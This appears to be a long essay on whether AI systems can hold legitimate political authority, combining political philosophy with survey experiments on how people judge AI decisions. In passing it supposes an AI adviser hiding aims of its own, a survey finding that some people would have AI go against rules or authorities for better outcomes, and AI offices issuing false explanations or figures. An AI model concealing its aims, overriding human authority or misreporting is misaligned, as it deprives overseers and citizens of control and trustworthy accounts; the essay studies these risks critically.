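The philosopher Thomas Christiano would object to rule by the best decision-maker even if everyone agreed on who that was. He holds that a just society advances everyone's interests equally, and that people must be able to see that it does. He bases the second requirement on the facts that people disagree about justice, make mistakes, and tend to understand their own interests better than other people's. A ruler who imposes her own idea of equal treatment will probably favour people like herself without noticing. The people she overlooks then cannot know that she has treated them as equals, and they have good reason to suspect that she hasn't.

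Christiano thinks a democratic legislature has authority over citizens who disagree with it because an equal vote is a form of equal treatment that anyone can check. If you ignore a law because you are sure your own view of justice is better, you put your judgement above that of your fellow citizens. The legislature has no authority when it violates this equal treatment itself, for example by taking the vote away from a minority.

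A defender of AI rule can reasonably reply that the biases Christiano worries about belong to rulers who have a class, a home town and children to provide for. An AI system has none of these. It could give every resident's interests equal weight, publish the figures, and leave no human being ranked above any other, with everyone equally lacking a vote.

But Estlund's coin flip would also leave everyone equal, because no one would have any influence. Published figures help only people who accept the way the system measures their interests, and a devout farmer and a secular banker may not accept the same measure. A system can also pick up slanted judgements from its training data or from the people who trained it. The reply is strongest against human dictators and experts. It doesn't give residents the form of equality the vote gave them, which they could recognise without first agreeing about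 what is good for them.

Christiano's position leaves AI a large role below the legislature. He treats the authority of courts and agencies as mainly instrumental, because they exist to carry out the aims of the elected assembly and protect public equality. He also favours a division of labour in which citizens choose a society's aims and specialists work out the means. An AI-run benefits office could fit this scheme well, but offices also shape the aims they carry out. If parliament grants benefits to people who make "reasonable efforts" to find work, whoever decides which efforts are reasonable also decides part of what the law requires.

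### Reasons the public can follow

The political theorists Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari extend Christiano's argument to such offices. They hold that an official decision has democratic legitimacy only if it serves the legislature's aims, rests on reasons that connect those aims to the case at hand, and comes with reasons that people can access. They call this last requirement publicity. It differs from open government because it protects people as subjects of the law rather than as its makers.

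They argue that machine learning often fails on both reasons and access. The police can fine a driver because her car was measurably over the speed limit, but not because she owns a sports car and sports car owners tend to speed. A model that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending by her similarity to past offenders is closer to the second case. It may also be impossible to read the reasons off the model, because they are spread over a vast number of numerical weights.

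Human officials are less transparent than this contrast suggests. A policeman who recognises a suspect can rarely explain how, and a judge may write down reasons that had little to do with her verdict. Beckman and his colleagues accept the first of these points and conclude that a camera may take over recognising faces with no loss of legitimacy. In the end they don't require accessible reasons for every decision, as long as the decision to bring in the technology is public and reasoned and people can appeal to a body that doesn't use it. The imaginary housing benefits office, with its statute and its judge, would come close to meeting these conditions.

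Lazar's requirements are more demanding. He asks what any power over people is for, how its holders use it, and who has the right to hold it. Competence can settle only the first question. Using power properly means keeping it within limits, applying known rules consistently, and letting people challenge decisions and replace the decision-makers. The right to govern comes from the authorisation of the governed, which using power wisely doesn't provide.

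He then argues that authorisation can't work in secret. Suppose a town has a computer secretly pick 100 residents at random to be litter constables, and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up a wrapper you didn't drop. She was chosen, but she can't prove it and you can't check. Lazar thinks she has given you no reason to obey, and that the town has failed to create any constables. A public that can't tell whether its rulers are acting legitimately is in the same position, so the powerful owe it explanations.

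Lazar thinks the people who run a decision system owe explanations mainly to the whole community, and only secondarily to the person affected. If an unauthorised system gives you exactly the benefit you deserve, you may have nothing to complain about, but your fellow citizens do, because somebody is exercising power that they never granted. Not every decision has to be explained, as long as a reasonably competent citizen could work out that the system as a whole is legitimate. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Lazar's standard covers more than the decision rules. The people in charge would also have to show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons.

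A sceptic might answer that a good audit could replace most of this. Inspectors could give a benefits system thousands of made-up claims that differ only in the claimant's name or religion, and confirm that it treats them alike, without understanding how it works inside. That would be better evidence of impartiality than most human offices could offer. But the audit would cover only the kinds of claim the inspectors thought of, and it could not show that the system decided for the right reasons.

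The Irish philosopher John Danaher worries more about what happens when such systems spread. He adapted Estlund's objection to rule by experts into what he calls the threat of algocracy, meaning government by algorithms. He argues that legitimate procedures require people to take part in decisions and understand them, and that relying on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding, even as results improve. One problem is secrecy, which publishing the algorithm would fix. The more serious problem is that people can't understand the algorithm even after seeing it. Danaher considers remedies including human review, technology that improves people's own reasoning, and partnerships between individuals and algorithms, but doubts that any will be enough.

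Few voters understand their country's tax code or its central bank's economic models either, but for now some people do, and a parliamentary committee can question them. If the last people who understood benefits law retired because the system could run without them, the committee would have nobody to question.

### An adviser whose reasons nobody can follow

Suppose an AI system has advised a government for twenty years. It publishes each recommendation in advance, along with a forecast. An independent office checks the forecasts, and none has been wrong. The government once ignored its advice to build a reservoir, and a drought came in the year the system had forecast. When asked for its reasons, the system gives a calculation with billions of terms. Other systems have tried to explain the calculation in plain English, but their explanations contradict each other.

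Raz can accept a good deal from this adviser. His theory also requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. A public record lets people form such beliefs without following the reasons behind the advice, just as they can trust a thermometer without knowing any physics. Kirby asks whether Raz also needs people actually to hold the belief. If so, the adviser has no authority yet over a villager who could learn from the record that it is reliable but has never looked.

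It is hard to know which new decisions the adviser's record applies to. When people understand why a method works, they can often tell when it is about to stop working. An engineer who knows why a type of bridge stands up also knows not to build it from a weaker steel. But nobody can tell whether the adviser's next question is like the thousands it has answered correctly or is the first of a new kind. Twenty years of good forecasts about water and wheat are weak evidence that it would give good advice about whether to go to war. The forecasts would also look the same if the adviser had aims of its own but had not yet had a reason to act on them.

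Arneson would have to take that risk into account, but if it were small enough, he should be willing to let the adviser govern. Estlund should concede that doubts about its forecasts are no longer reasonable, but he would still ask what gives it the right to rule. Lazar would presumably reject it as a ruler, since no citizen could establish that it reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. Danaher would see it as the clearest case of the threat he describes, because it would produce superb results with hardly any human understanding.

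The adviser causes the most trouble for the right of appeal. Suppose it starts deciding benefit claims, with the same perfect record, and a claimant uses the right Beckman and his colleagues require to appeal a refusal to a human judge. The judge can't examine the adviser's reasons, so she can only decide the case afresh. She will either agree with the adviser, in which case the appeal changes nothing, or be wrong. Anyone who still wants the appeal must value it for something other than accuracy, perhaps because it gives the claimant a hearing from someone who has to answer her. In real life the appeal is easier to defend, because no system is perfect and appeals are one way of finding out where it fails.

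This adviser's record is best understood as creating a duty to listen to it, but not a right to rule. A minister who ignored its advice on a whim would seriously wrong the public, who would run short of water, but she would not wrong the adviser. If she ignored a court or a parliament, by contrast, she would be defying its authority.

### Who decides what counts as better

The adviser's record could be judged perfect because everybody agreed on what a drought is. Most political decisions have no such agreed standard, but the first premise of the argument for AI authority depends on somebody having settled what "better" means.

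Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that helps American courts decide whether to hold people before trial. Northpointe, the company that made it, keeps how the program works secret. In the past, the only way to influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once was through legislatures and courts. Northpointe's chief executive could do it by telling engineers to use one understanding of fairness instead of another.

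A made-up example shows how much could depend on that instruction. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, a high score means a 60% chance of reoffending and a low score means a 20% chance. The score is fair in one sense, because it means the same risk for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50 | 25 |
| Low scores | 50 | 75 |
| People who reoffend | 40 | 30 |
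| People who don't reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| High scores among those who don't | 20 (33%) | 10 (14%) |

People in group A who would never have reoffended are more than twice as likely to get a high score, and perhaps to wait for trial in jail. That is plainly unjust on another understanding of fairness. Engineers could equalize the rates in the bottom row, but then a high score would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, no score can be fair in both senses. More computing power won't settle which sense to prefer. Somebody has to choose, and with COMPAS it could be a businessman unknown to defendants and voters.

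General-purpose language models extend the same problem to far more decisions. Engel notes that companies train these models on similar text but then adjust them with their own feedback and restrictions, much of which they don't disclose. He and his colleagues gave four leading models three versions of a well-known moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. All four were more willing than human participants to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley. Anthropic's Claude was very reluctant to push someone off a bridge or let one patient die for the sake of five others, while the other three models were quite willing. A health ministry that bought one of these models to allocate treatment might also be adopting its position on whether to sacrifice one patient for others, even though no one had raised the question in parliament.

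The ministry could write its own values into the instructions, but only up to a point. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares models to judges, who rely on rules and precedents until a case comes up that these don't settle. A judge then has to draw on values such as justice or good policy, and so does a model. No legislature can foresee every case, so some of the model's values will come from the company's training, however careful the instructions are. But a judge holds office under the law, publishes her reasons, and can be overruled.

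AI systems may also be unable to hold authority themselves. In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma holds that only personal, rationally competent beings can issue authoritative directives. If he is right, and if today's AI systems are not such beings, their decisions have authority only when they carry the authority of some person or institution, such as the parliament that set the system up, as with traffic lights. If nobody with authority is behind the system, its decisions are just the company's power over people. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's distinction between performance and recognition is relevant here, since a company can buy performance but not recognition.

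In practice, responsibility will rarely rest in one place. *How AI transforms democratic governance*, from Institutet för Framtidsstudier, describes a project in which the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and H. Orri Stefánsson are developing the idea of "distributed discretion". They treat administrative authority as spread across technical infrastructure, system design, legal decisions and the means citizens have of contesting them. A legislature could assert control at each of these points. It could itself choose and publish the definition of fairness, and give independent inspectors access to the training process to check that the company had followed it. A system that then did well by that definition would have a decent claim to be carrying out the public's decisions. If the legislature left the definition to the company, the company would be making part of the law, and even excellent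 results would be measured by a standard that no voter chose.

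## How people judge decisions made by AI

Even if a legislature publishes its definition of fairness, most people whose cases an AI system decides will never read it. They will know the decision and, if someone tells them, that a machine made it. To find out how much the decision-maker matters to people, researchers describe a decision to them and vary who or what makes it.

Most of the experiments in this section took place between 2019 and 2024, when AI systems were weaker than they are now. A participant in 2019 had probably never had a real conversation with a chatbot. Participants also judged a short description rather than a system they had used, so their answers depend partly on what they imagined.

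### One EU budget and three deciders

In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, Starke and Lünich (2020) measured input, throughput and output legitimacy in a single experiment. In April 2019, 572 unpaid members of a German survey panel read about 250 words on how the EU divides its annual budget. One group read that EU politicians made the decision, as they do now. A second read that an AI system made it alone, and a third that the system proposed a budget and politicians passed it. Everyone saw the same pie chart of the resulting budget.

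Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 5. The input questions covered whether all citizens had a chance to take part, and whether people like the participant could voice opinions and influence the decision. The throughput questions covered how fair, satisfactory and appropriate the process was. The first output measure covered whether the process would achieve four EU goals, such as better transport links and environmental protection, and the second covered whether participants accepted the decision, agreed with it and felt satisfied with it.

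The table gives each arrangement's score relative to politicians deciding alone, in points on the five-point scale.

| Measure | AI proposes, politicians pass | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Input: having a say | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Throughput: a fair and appropriate process | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Output: achieving the goals | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Output: accepting the decision | +0.03 | −0.35 |

AI alone scored lower than politicians on every measure. The hybrid scored lower than politicians only on input, and its other differences from them are small enough to be due to chance. AI alone also scored lower than the hybrid on every measure, although chance could explain the gap on achieving the goals.

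Participants liked an identical budget less when a machine had drawn it up. This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that AI would get higher output scores than politicians. A real AI system might therefore have to perform better than politicians to get the same rating. But participants had no track record to judge the system by. They were told that it would use all available data to deliver optimal results, but not what "optimal" meant, and they could reasonably doubt the claim.

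The effects were modest, and politicians provided a low baseline for comparison, averaging only 1.90 out of 5 on input legitimacy. The participants were also unusually well educated, which may have made them friendlier to the EU than Germans in general. Some of them don't seem to have pictured a machine acting alone. The AI-only group rated the size of politicians' role at 2.6 out of 5 on average, perhaps because they assumed somebody must have set the system up.

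The questions also measured the underlying concepts only loosely. None covered accountability or protection for minorities, and a participant could call a process "satisfactory" for almost any reason. No participant lost anything, so the answers can't show whether people would obey a decision that went against them.

### A citizens' council or a computer

In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used similar measures for a decision that people could picture more easily. In July and August 2022, 1,205 Germans, recruited with quotas to match the population on age, gender and education, read about choosing sites for wind turbines. Depending on the version, either a citizens' council or an AI system picked out possible sites. The AI system used data that included how far local people accepted wind power. Regional officials had to approve the sites in both versions,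 so the study can't show what people think of AI acting alone.

The council scored 0.23 points higher on having a say, at about 3.0 against 2.8. Throughput and both measures of output did not differ detectably.

This is a small advantage for the council, given how much the comparison favoured it. German planners don't routinely use citizens' councils, and the AI system might have matched or beaten ordinary officials working without one. The result suggests that people might accept data about their opinions as a partial substitute for public debate, since these participants rated the AI system nearly as highly as the council on having a say, even though the council's members met to discuss the sites.

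Participants' opinions of wind power mattered far more than who had proposed the sites. Someone whose opinion was one point more favourable scored about 0.9 points higher on accepting the decision. Engel and colleagues' tax experiment also suggested that people care mostly about the outcome.

The researchers also tested whether an emergency would make people more willing to accept AI. Half the participants read a quotation in which Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, described energy as a weapon. The quotation had no detectable effect on any of the ratings. This was a weak test, because Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and the resulting energy crisis was already in the news.

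### Accuracy against human involvement

An experiment on British permits gives the best evidence that people will trade human involvement for good results. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, surveyed 2,143 UK residents in December 2019. Participants repeatedly chose between two imaginary permit systems whose features varied at random, a method Adserà and colleagues also used to study elections.

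Every participant judged systems for issuing work visas and systems for issuing parking permits. For parking, some participants were told that councils gave out permits by location, which left officials little discretion, and the rest were told that councils considered need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or took away from the chance that people chose a system.

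| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Each application costs £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision, not none of it | +4 | +3 | +1 |

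For visas, better accuracy had more than four times the effect of giving officials three-quarters of the decision. Human involvement had an even smaller effect for parking permits, and that effect may have been due to chance. People disliked inaccurate or secretive systems about as much when officials did most of the work as when they did less. The officials' share of the decision also made almost no difference to how fair participants rated each system.

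The right to appeal mattered more than who made the original decision. This fits the importance that Beckman and his colleagues give to appeals. However, participants were told that an appeal was possible but not who would hear it, so they may or may not have pictured a human.

Horvath and colleagues' experiment made it unusually easy for participants to value results. It presented the algorithm's accuracy as an established fact, next to its price, whereas a real visa applicant would have to decide whether to believe the Home Office's figures. Accuracy was also easy to favor when the alternative was an algorithm that got one case in five wrong. Because every system on offer used some AI, the experiment shows which kind of AI system people prefer, but not how many would rather have none.

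### The human–AI fairness gap

The human–AI fairness gap is the tendency to judge a decision as less fair when a machine makes it than when a person does. Courts are an obvious place to study it because a judge can send someone to prison.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decider was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but had the final say. Participants saw algorithms' decisions as less fair than humans', but giving a human the final say could remove the gap. Some of this evidence dates from September 2025 or earlier, when a seminar abstract from ACLE (2025), a law and economics centre in Amsterdam, reported over 4,800 observations. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir,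 Rose and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 264 participants, also found that full automation made legal decisions seem less fair and that human oversight still mattered.

A small human role may be enough for people to accept a decision made by AI. In the EU budget experiment, politicians only had to pass the system's proposal, yet participants rated the process about as highly as one that politicians ran alone. A government could exploit this by having ministers sign whatever an AI system recommended. The public might still regard the decisions as the ministers' own, although the system was making nearly all of them. Public approval would then be weak evidence that people were still in charge.

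Giving reasons is another way to narrow the gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap* with 4,250 participants and three kinds of public decision: where in the country to send refugees, which children get daycare places and whom a university admits. They varied whether a human or a machine decided and what reasons it gave. People again rated automated decisions as less fair overall. Reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and reasons that were specific enough to the individual closed most of the gap. A law journal published the study in 2026, but the data are from 2024 or earlier.

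Suppose a nursery turns down a mother's application for her son. If the nursery tells her only that demand was high, she learns nothing about her case. It would be better to tell her that there were 40 places, her son came 43rd, and he ranked below children whose parents both work full time. She may still be angry, but she can see that somebody or something considered her application and check whether it got her working hours right.

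The weakness of this remedy is that false reasons can also make a decision seem fair. A language model can now write a personal letter to every applicant at almost no cost, whether or not the letter gives the real reasons for the decision. A dishonest office could send whichever explanation people found most soothing, and it might close the fairness gap as well as an honest one until an inspector compared the letters with the decisions.

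Human offices could also improve their ratings by giving better reasons. A caseworker with 60 files may not have time to write a proper explanation for each, but she could have an AI system draft the explanations and correct them herself.

### When people prefer the machine

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and concluded that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities and are more sceptical of AI that replaces human judgement. Only about one in eight of the studies used a survey experiment, which means much of this literature records what people say about AI in general. Engel reads the newer research as evidence that attitudes depend on context and that good design can change them. The kind of task, the stakes and the human alternative could each affect those attitudes.

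Lünich and colleagues describe a study by Ingrams and colleagues (2022) of the US tax service, in which people thought AI was more competent but saw human decisions as more sincere and benevolent. This partly supports the natural expectation that people would want a machine for mechanical tasks and a person for anything that needs judgement.

The results for British parking permits suggest the opposite. When officials had to weigh applicants' needs, participants seemed to want only a little human involvement. Giving officials a quarter of the decision made people 4 percentage points more likely to choose a system, but giving them three-quarters added only 1 point. People may have worried that officials with so much discretion would play favourites. The evidence is weak, however, because the 4-point effect is statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use.

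Studies disagree about whether people favor human or AI decisions when the stakes are high. Lünich and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Araujo and colleagues in which people saw automated decisions as fairer than human ones in high-impact areas such as health and justice. But they also cite research in which people preferred human advisers for risky financial decisions, and Chen and colleagues found that people considered machines less fair in court. High stakes give people reason to want both the more accurate decider and somebody they can hold responsible. Which matters more to them probably depends on how much they trust the machine's accuracy.

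Distrust of the human alternative is a more promising explanation. In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao and Wright (2022) asked 970 Americans in October 2020 to choose who should check applications for welfare. Each reviewer was described as either an algorithm or an official of a given race and gender, with a given amount of training. Participants were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose a reviewer if it was human. Training mattered much more, as they were about 30 points more likely to choose a reviewer with five or six years of it than one with less than a year.

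Black participants clearly preferred a Black official to an algorithm, but they had no clear preference when the official was white or Hispanic. Gaozhao and Wright had predicted a preference for the algorithm in that case. The comparison used only some of the Black participants' choices, so it could have missed a modest preference in either direction.

Other answers suggest that the human advantage lay in applying equity. Participants gave officials about 38% higher odds than algorithms of being able to do this, but thought the two equally likely to apply rules consistently. The task was a routine check with low stakes. In a 2021 study of traffic tickets by Miller and Keiser, which Gaozhao and Wright discuss, Black participants tended to see automated enforcement more favourably than police officers, while white participants did not.

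Distrust of algorithms doesn't explain every unfavourable judgement of their decisions. In *Ruled by Robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan ran an online experiment with more than 200 people in Britain and Germany. Participants earned money from tasks and could choose whether a person or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute it. More than 60% chose the algorithm, and concern about human bias did not account for the preference. Yet participants rated the decisions more favourably when a human had made them.

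People may therefore choose a machine in advance and still be less happy with its decisions. Their ratings depended mainly on how much money they received and what they thought was fair. They tolerated a division based on a principle they didn't share, but reacted strongly against one that followed no recognisable principle. This helps explain why reasons matter so much, since they can show people the principle behind a decision they dislike.

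People who expect officials to treat them badly are likely to be the most willing users of an AI system. But an impartial machine protects them only from the prejudices of the people who apply the rules. An AI-run office that enforced Croatia's certificate of origin consistently and politely would still have turned Serbs away.

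## Whether good performance wins AI more acceptance

Most people in these experiments judged systems they had never used. But by 2025, many people had used chatbots for a year or more, and commentators were reporting that the public trusted chatbots more than politicians. That would be good evidence that AI can win political support by being useful, but only if people meant they wanted AI to do the politicians' work.

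### What the 58% refers to

Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports on the fourth round of Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that gathers public opinion on AI. The round took place in 2025 and included 1,052 people from 68 countries. Of these, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. On a separate question, 38% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives.

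The Collective Intelligence Project has since used the 58% figure for other claims. *How the World Lives with AI* gives it as the share of people who trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives, and puts agreement that AI could make better decisions at 37%. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its year, gives 58% as the share who agreed that AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. This last use is probably a mix-up, since the project's other posts put that share at 37% or 38%, and Agnew, its research director, also gives 37%.

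The original answers don't fully support even the "more than" version. If 58% trust chatbots and 28% trust officials, the share who trust chatbots but not officials could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusts both.

The two kinds of trust also differ because a chatbot that helps you write a letter to your landlord can act purely in your interests, while an official who has to close one of two clinics can't do that for both neighbourhoods. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), a newsletter that repeated the headline, concedes that the two are not quite comparable. The family doctor is a better comparison for the chatbot. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, people trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

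Agnew puts trust in AI companies at 34.6%, compared with 56.6% for the chatbots they make. A government that handed decisions to AI would usually have to buy the system from one of these companies.

The sample was less global than it sounds. Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research, recruited the participants. It gave each world region a share of the sample proportional to its population, but where participants were hard to find, it took people from any country in the region, first come, first served (Banks, 2025, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*).

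Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, checked the first seven rounds against the world's population for the project. The balance of men and women was almost perfect. But when Hadfield divided people by country, gender and age together, about two-thirds of the sample was in the wrong groups. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 would have about a fifth in the wrong groups, because there are nearly 2,700 groups. Reweighting the answers can correct some of this, but a typical round then gives only as much information as a random sample of about 189 people. The margin of error on a figure such as 37% grows from about 3 points to about 7. Rural people were especially scarce, and no weighting can recover the views of groups with nobody in the sample.

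### Better decisions, but not on our behalf

The ninth round, in 2026, included a more direct question about handing over power. It had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, two-thirds of them under 35. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that 3.7% of participants most wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, while 49.7% preferred an AI that helped them understand the issues so they could decide for themselves.

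The survey also asked participants to suppose that AI decided more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Yet 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives.

These answers are compatible. Since 3.7% is about a tenth of 36.6%, at least about nine in ten of those who thought AI could decide better must have preferred some other arrangement for their community. Someone with a low opinion of politicians can believe that AI would make better decisions and still not want it in charge. Estlund draws a similar distinction between being right and being boss.

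At least 45% of every demographic group the project measured agreed with the explanation that humans should make the decisions because humans, unlike AI, have to live with the consequences. Better AI performance would not resolve this objection, because the objection isn't about competence.

However, the 3.7% mostly reflects a rejection of delegation in general, since only 8.4% wanted a human to decide for them. Of the 12.1% who would let somebody or something else decide, nearly a third chose the AI. Participants could also choose to decide for themselves, which is realistic for decisions about a village hall but not about a national tax code. If the only options had been a minister and an AI system, the AI would surely have got more than 3.7%.

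A question's wording can change the result a great deal. In 2025, 28% of participants thought an AI system should go against the rules or the authorities if it worked out that doing so would produce a better outcome, according to the same review that probably misplaced the 58%. That question emphasised the better outcome and didn't mention that people would lose their say.

People were also more willing to let AI apply rules than make them. A third would rather have an AI quickly apply existing rules than have a longer in-person meeting. More people wanted help from AI (47.8%) than from humans (28.0%) with decisions about spending local taxes.

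The project suggests that these attitudes may change and raises the concern that people could give up their say by default. Among participants, 30.6% were comfortable with an AI generating their arguments, 26.6% with an AI representing those arguments, and 9.5% with an AI attending a meeting in their place. Someone who let an AI do all three would hand over most of her part in the decision without choosing to be governed by AI. She might do so because she was busy, whether or not she thought the AI had a right to decide.

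### Helping politicians and replacing them

National surveys show a similar gap between accepting AI's help and accepting its decisions. In *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, König (2022) asked 1,115 Germans to rate six uses of AI on a five-point scale. The uses ranged from routine paperwork, through advising ministries and members of parliament, to making politicians' decisions and standing for election. Support fell as the AI's authority rose, and only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint. About 10% of respondents rated even the most far-reaching uses at or above the midpoint.

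König's results look very different from a well-known 2021 poll by IE University in Spain, which suggested that about half of Europeans would replace members of parliament with AI. The poll asked whether people favoured cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. As König points out, some of those who agreed may just have wanted a smaller parliament.

He also asked people what kind of democracy they wanted, and compared their answers with their support for AI replacing politicians.

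| Conception of democracy | What it emphasises | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Competing views and a continuing chance to challenge decisions | Lower |
| Populist | Carrying out the one true will of the people | Lower |
| Technocratic | Experts finding the best policy | No clear link |
| Majoritarian-relativist | Giving people whatever they currently want | Higher |
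| Post-democratic | Leaving politics to professional politicians | Higher |

The result for technocrats is surprising, because rule by AI looks like the purest form of rule by expertise. König suggests that people who want experts in charge have human experts in mind. The people most open to AI were those who cared little how politics worked as long as it produced good results. They come closest to judging a government by its output alone, and they are the most likely to move their support to an institution that performs better.

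People who were more optimistic about AI in general were more supportive of using it for routine administration and for advice to politicians, while their views of democracy hardly mattered. That optimism was less than half as strongly linked to support for AI replacing politicians. König concludes that good experiences with AI outside politics could win it considerable support in government offices, but his survey can't test this because he questioned each person only once.

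Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, put similar questions to 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support), support for AI that helped members of parliament make better decisions averaged 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. Support for AI or robots making decisions for politicians averaged 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan. Nearly four in five UK respondents gave that idea the lowest score.

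As in Germany, believing in AI's benefits made much more difference to support for AI helping politicians than to support for AI replacing them. The researchers estimate that an otherwise average Briton who agreed as strongly as possible that AI has many beneficial applications would score about 2.7 on AI helping members of parliament and about 1.6 on AI deciding for them. If good performance improves people's opinion of AI, most of the added support may therefore go to hybrid arrangements. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study with a consistent result, in which more than 60% would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest.

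Neither survey supports the popular idea that people turn to AI because they have given up on politicians. König found that discontent with politics barely mattered. In both Britain and Japan, people who trusted the government were more willing to let members of parliament use AI, and in Japan they were also more willing to let AI decide. They may have assumed that a government they trusted would keep the system under control. In that case the AI's legitimacy depended on the government's, and a collapse of trust in government would weaken both.

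### Whether experience changes people's minds

If better performance reliably produced acceptance, acceptance should have risen as AI improved. In three survey rounds between March and August 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project found slightly more people each time agreeing that AI could make better decisions than their representatives. But the 2026 figure of 36.6% was about the same as a year earlier, although AI systems had become far more capable. The samples are too small to rule out a rise of several points, but the results count against a dramatic one. In August 2026, Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) described a public on both sides of the Atlantic still more wary of AI than impressed by it.

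A field experiment in the United States separated the effect of using AI from the effect of reading about it, which trends like these can't do. In February 2023, researchers hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked how far they supported using algorithms instead of people for public decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to parole and how to allocate food stamps. They then told each worker whether they had got a well-paid or a poorly paid task, and said that either an algorithm or a member of staff had made the choice. The researchers had actually assigned everyone at random, and the two tasks differed only in name and pay.

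The workers rated expert comments. Depending on the group, most of the comments were favourable to AI, most were unfavourable, or all were about fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers completed a final survey, which appeared to come from a different employer and again asked about algorithms in public policy.

Having an algorithm as boss made no detectable difference to the workers' views on using algorithms in parole or food stamp decisions, whether it had given them the good job or the bad one. The workers had noticed the algorithm, because those under it were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work.

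Reading favourable comments about AI made workers 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, compared with workers who read about fashion. Reading unfavourable comments made them 8 points less likely to. Favourable comments raised support even among people who had started out sceptical. Of all the workers who read favourable comments, the largest share (26%) found the one about AI's accuracy the most persuasive, and very few picked the ones about the failings of human decision-makers. The comments had little effect on support for using AI in decisions about parole and restraining orders, where support was lowest to begin with.

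This is some of the best evidence against the idea that people will come to accept AI government just by getting used to AI. It is weaker evidence about the effect of good performance, because the workers had a single brief encounter with the algorithm and could see whether its decision suited them but not whether it was right. Someone who had received accurate, prompt decisions from an AI-run tax office for ten years would know much more about how well it performed, and their experience would be much more relevant to whether people would accept AI government. Only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT, so many of them may also have had little idea of what AI could do.

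If reports of a system's performance persuade people more than their own dealings with it do, whoever writes the reports has a lot of power. An AI-run office could gain support by publishing good figures, even if they were false. That is another reason for a separate body to compile the figures.

Merely being aware of AI can also change how people see human officials. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a 2026 experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries, led by the political scientist Florian Stoeckel. Participants judged how likely they were to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job if AI made the decision and if human recruiters did. The researchers randomly varied which question came first.

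People worried more about discrimination by humans after thinking about AI, and less about discrimination by AI after thinking about human recruiters. Both effects favoured the AI, even though nobody had seen it perform. The mere idea of an AI alternative might therefore weaken a human institution's legitimacy. But the AI would not necessarily gain legitimacy as a result, since a job applicant could end up trusting neither.

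The experiment is also a reason for caution about any survey that asks about both chatbots and politicians, because question order could affect the gap between them. The effect appeared within minutes and may not last. Stoeckel expects comparisons like this to spread to other public decisions, which is plausible, but the experiment covered only hiring.

Voters in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, have had the chance to support an AI mayor. According to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, support fell in later elections, and the AI mayor received only 516 votes in 2022. The AI never ran the city, so voters had no results to judge. Its early support may have come mostly from novelty, which wears off, whereas support based on a good record might last.

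### Mistakes people can see

An AI system that governs will make mistakes in public, and people may judge them more harshly than a human's. Pickering and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as the tendency to reject algorithmic decisions after seeing even minor errors, despite good overall performance. The term comes from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, in which people could bet money on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than those who hadn't, even though many had seen it outperform the human.

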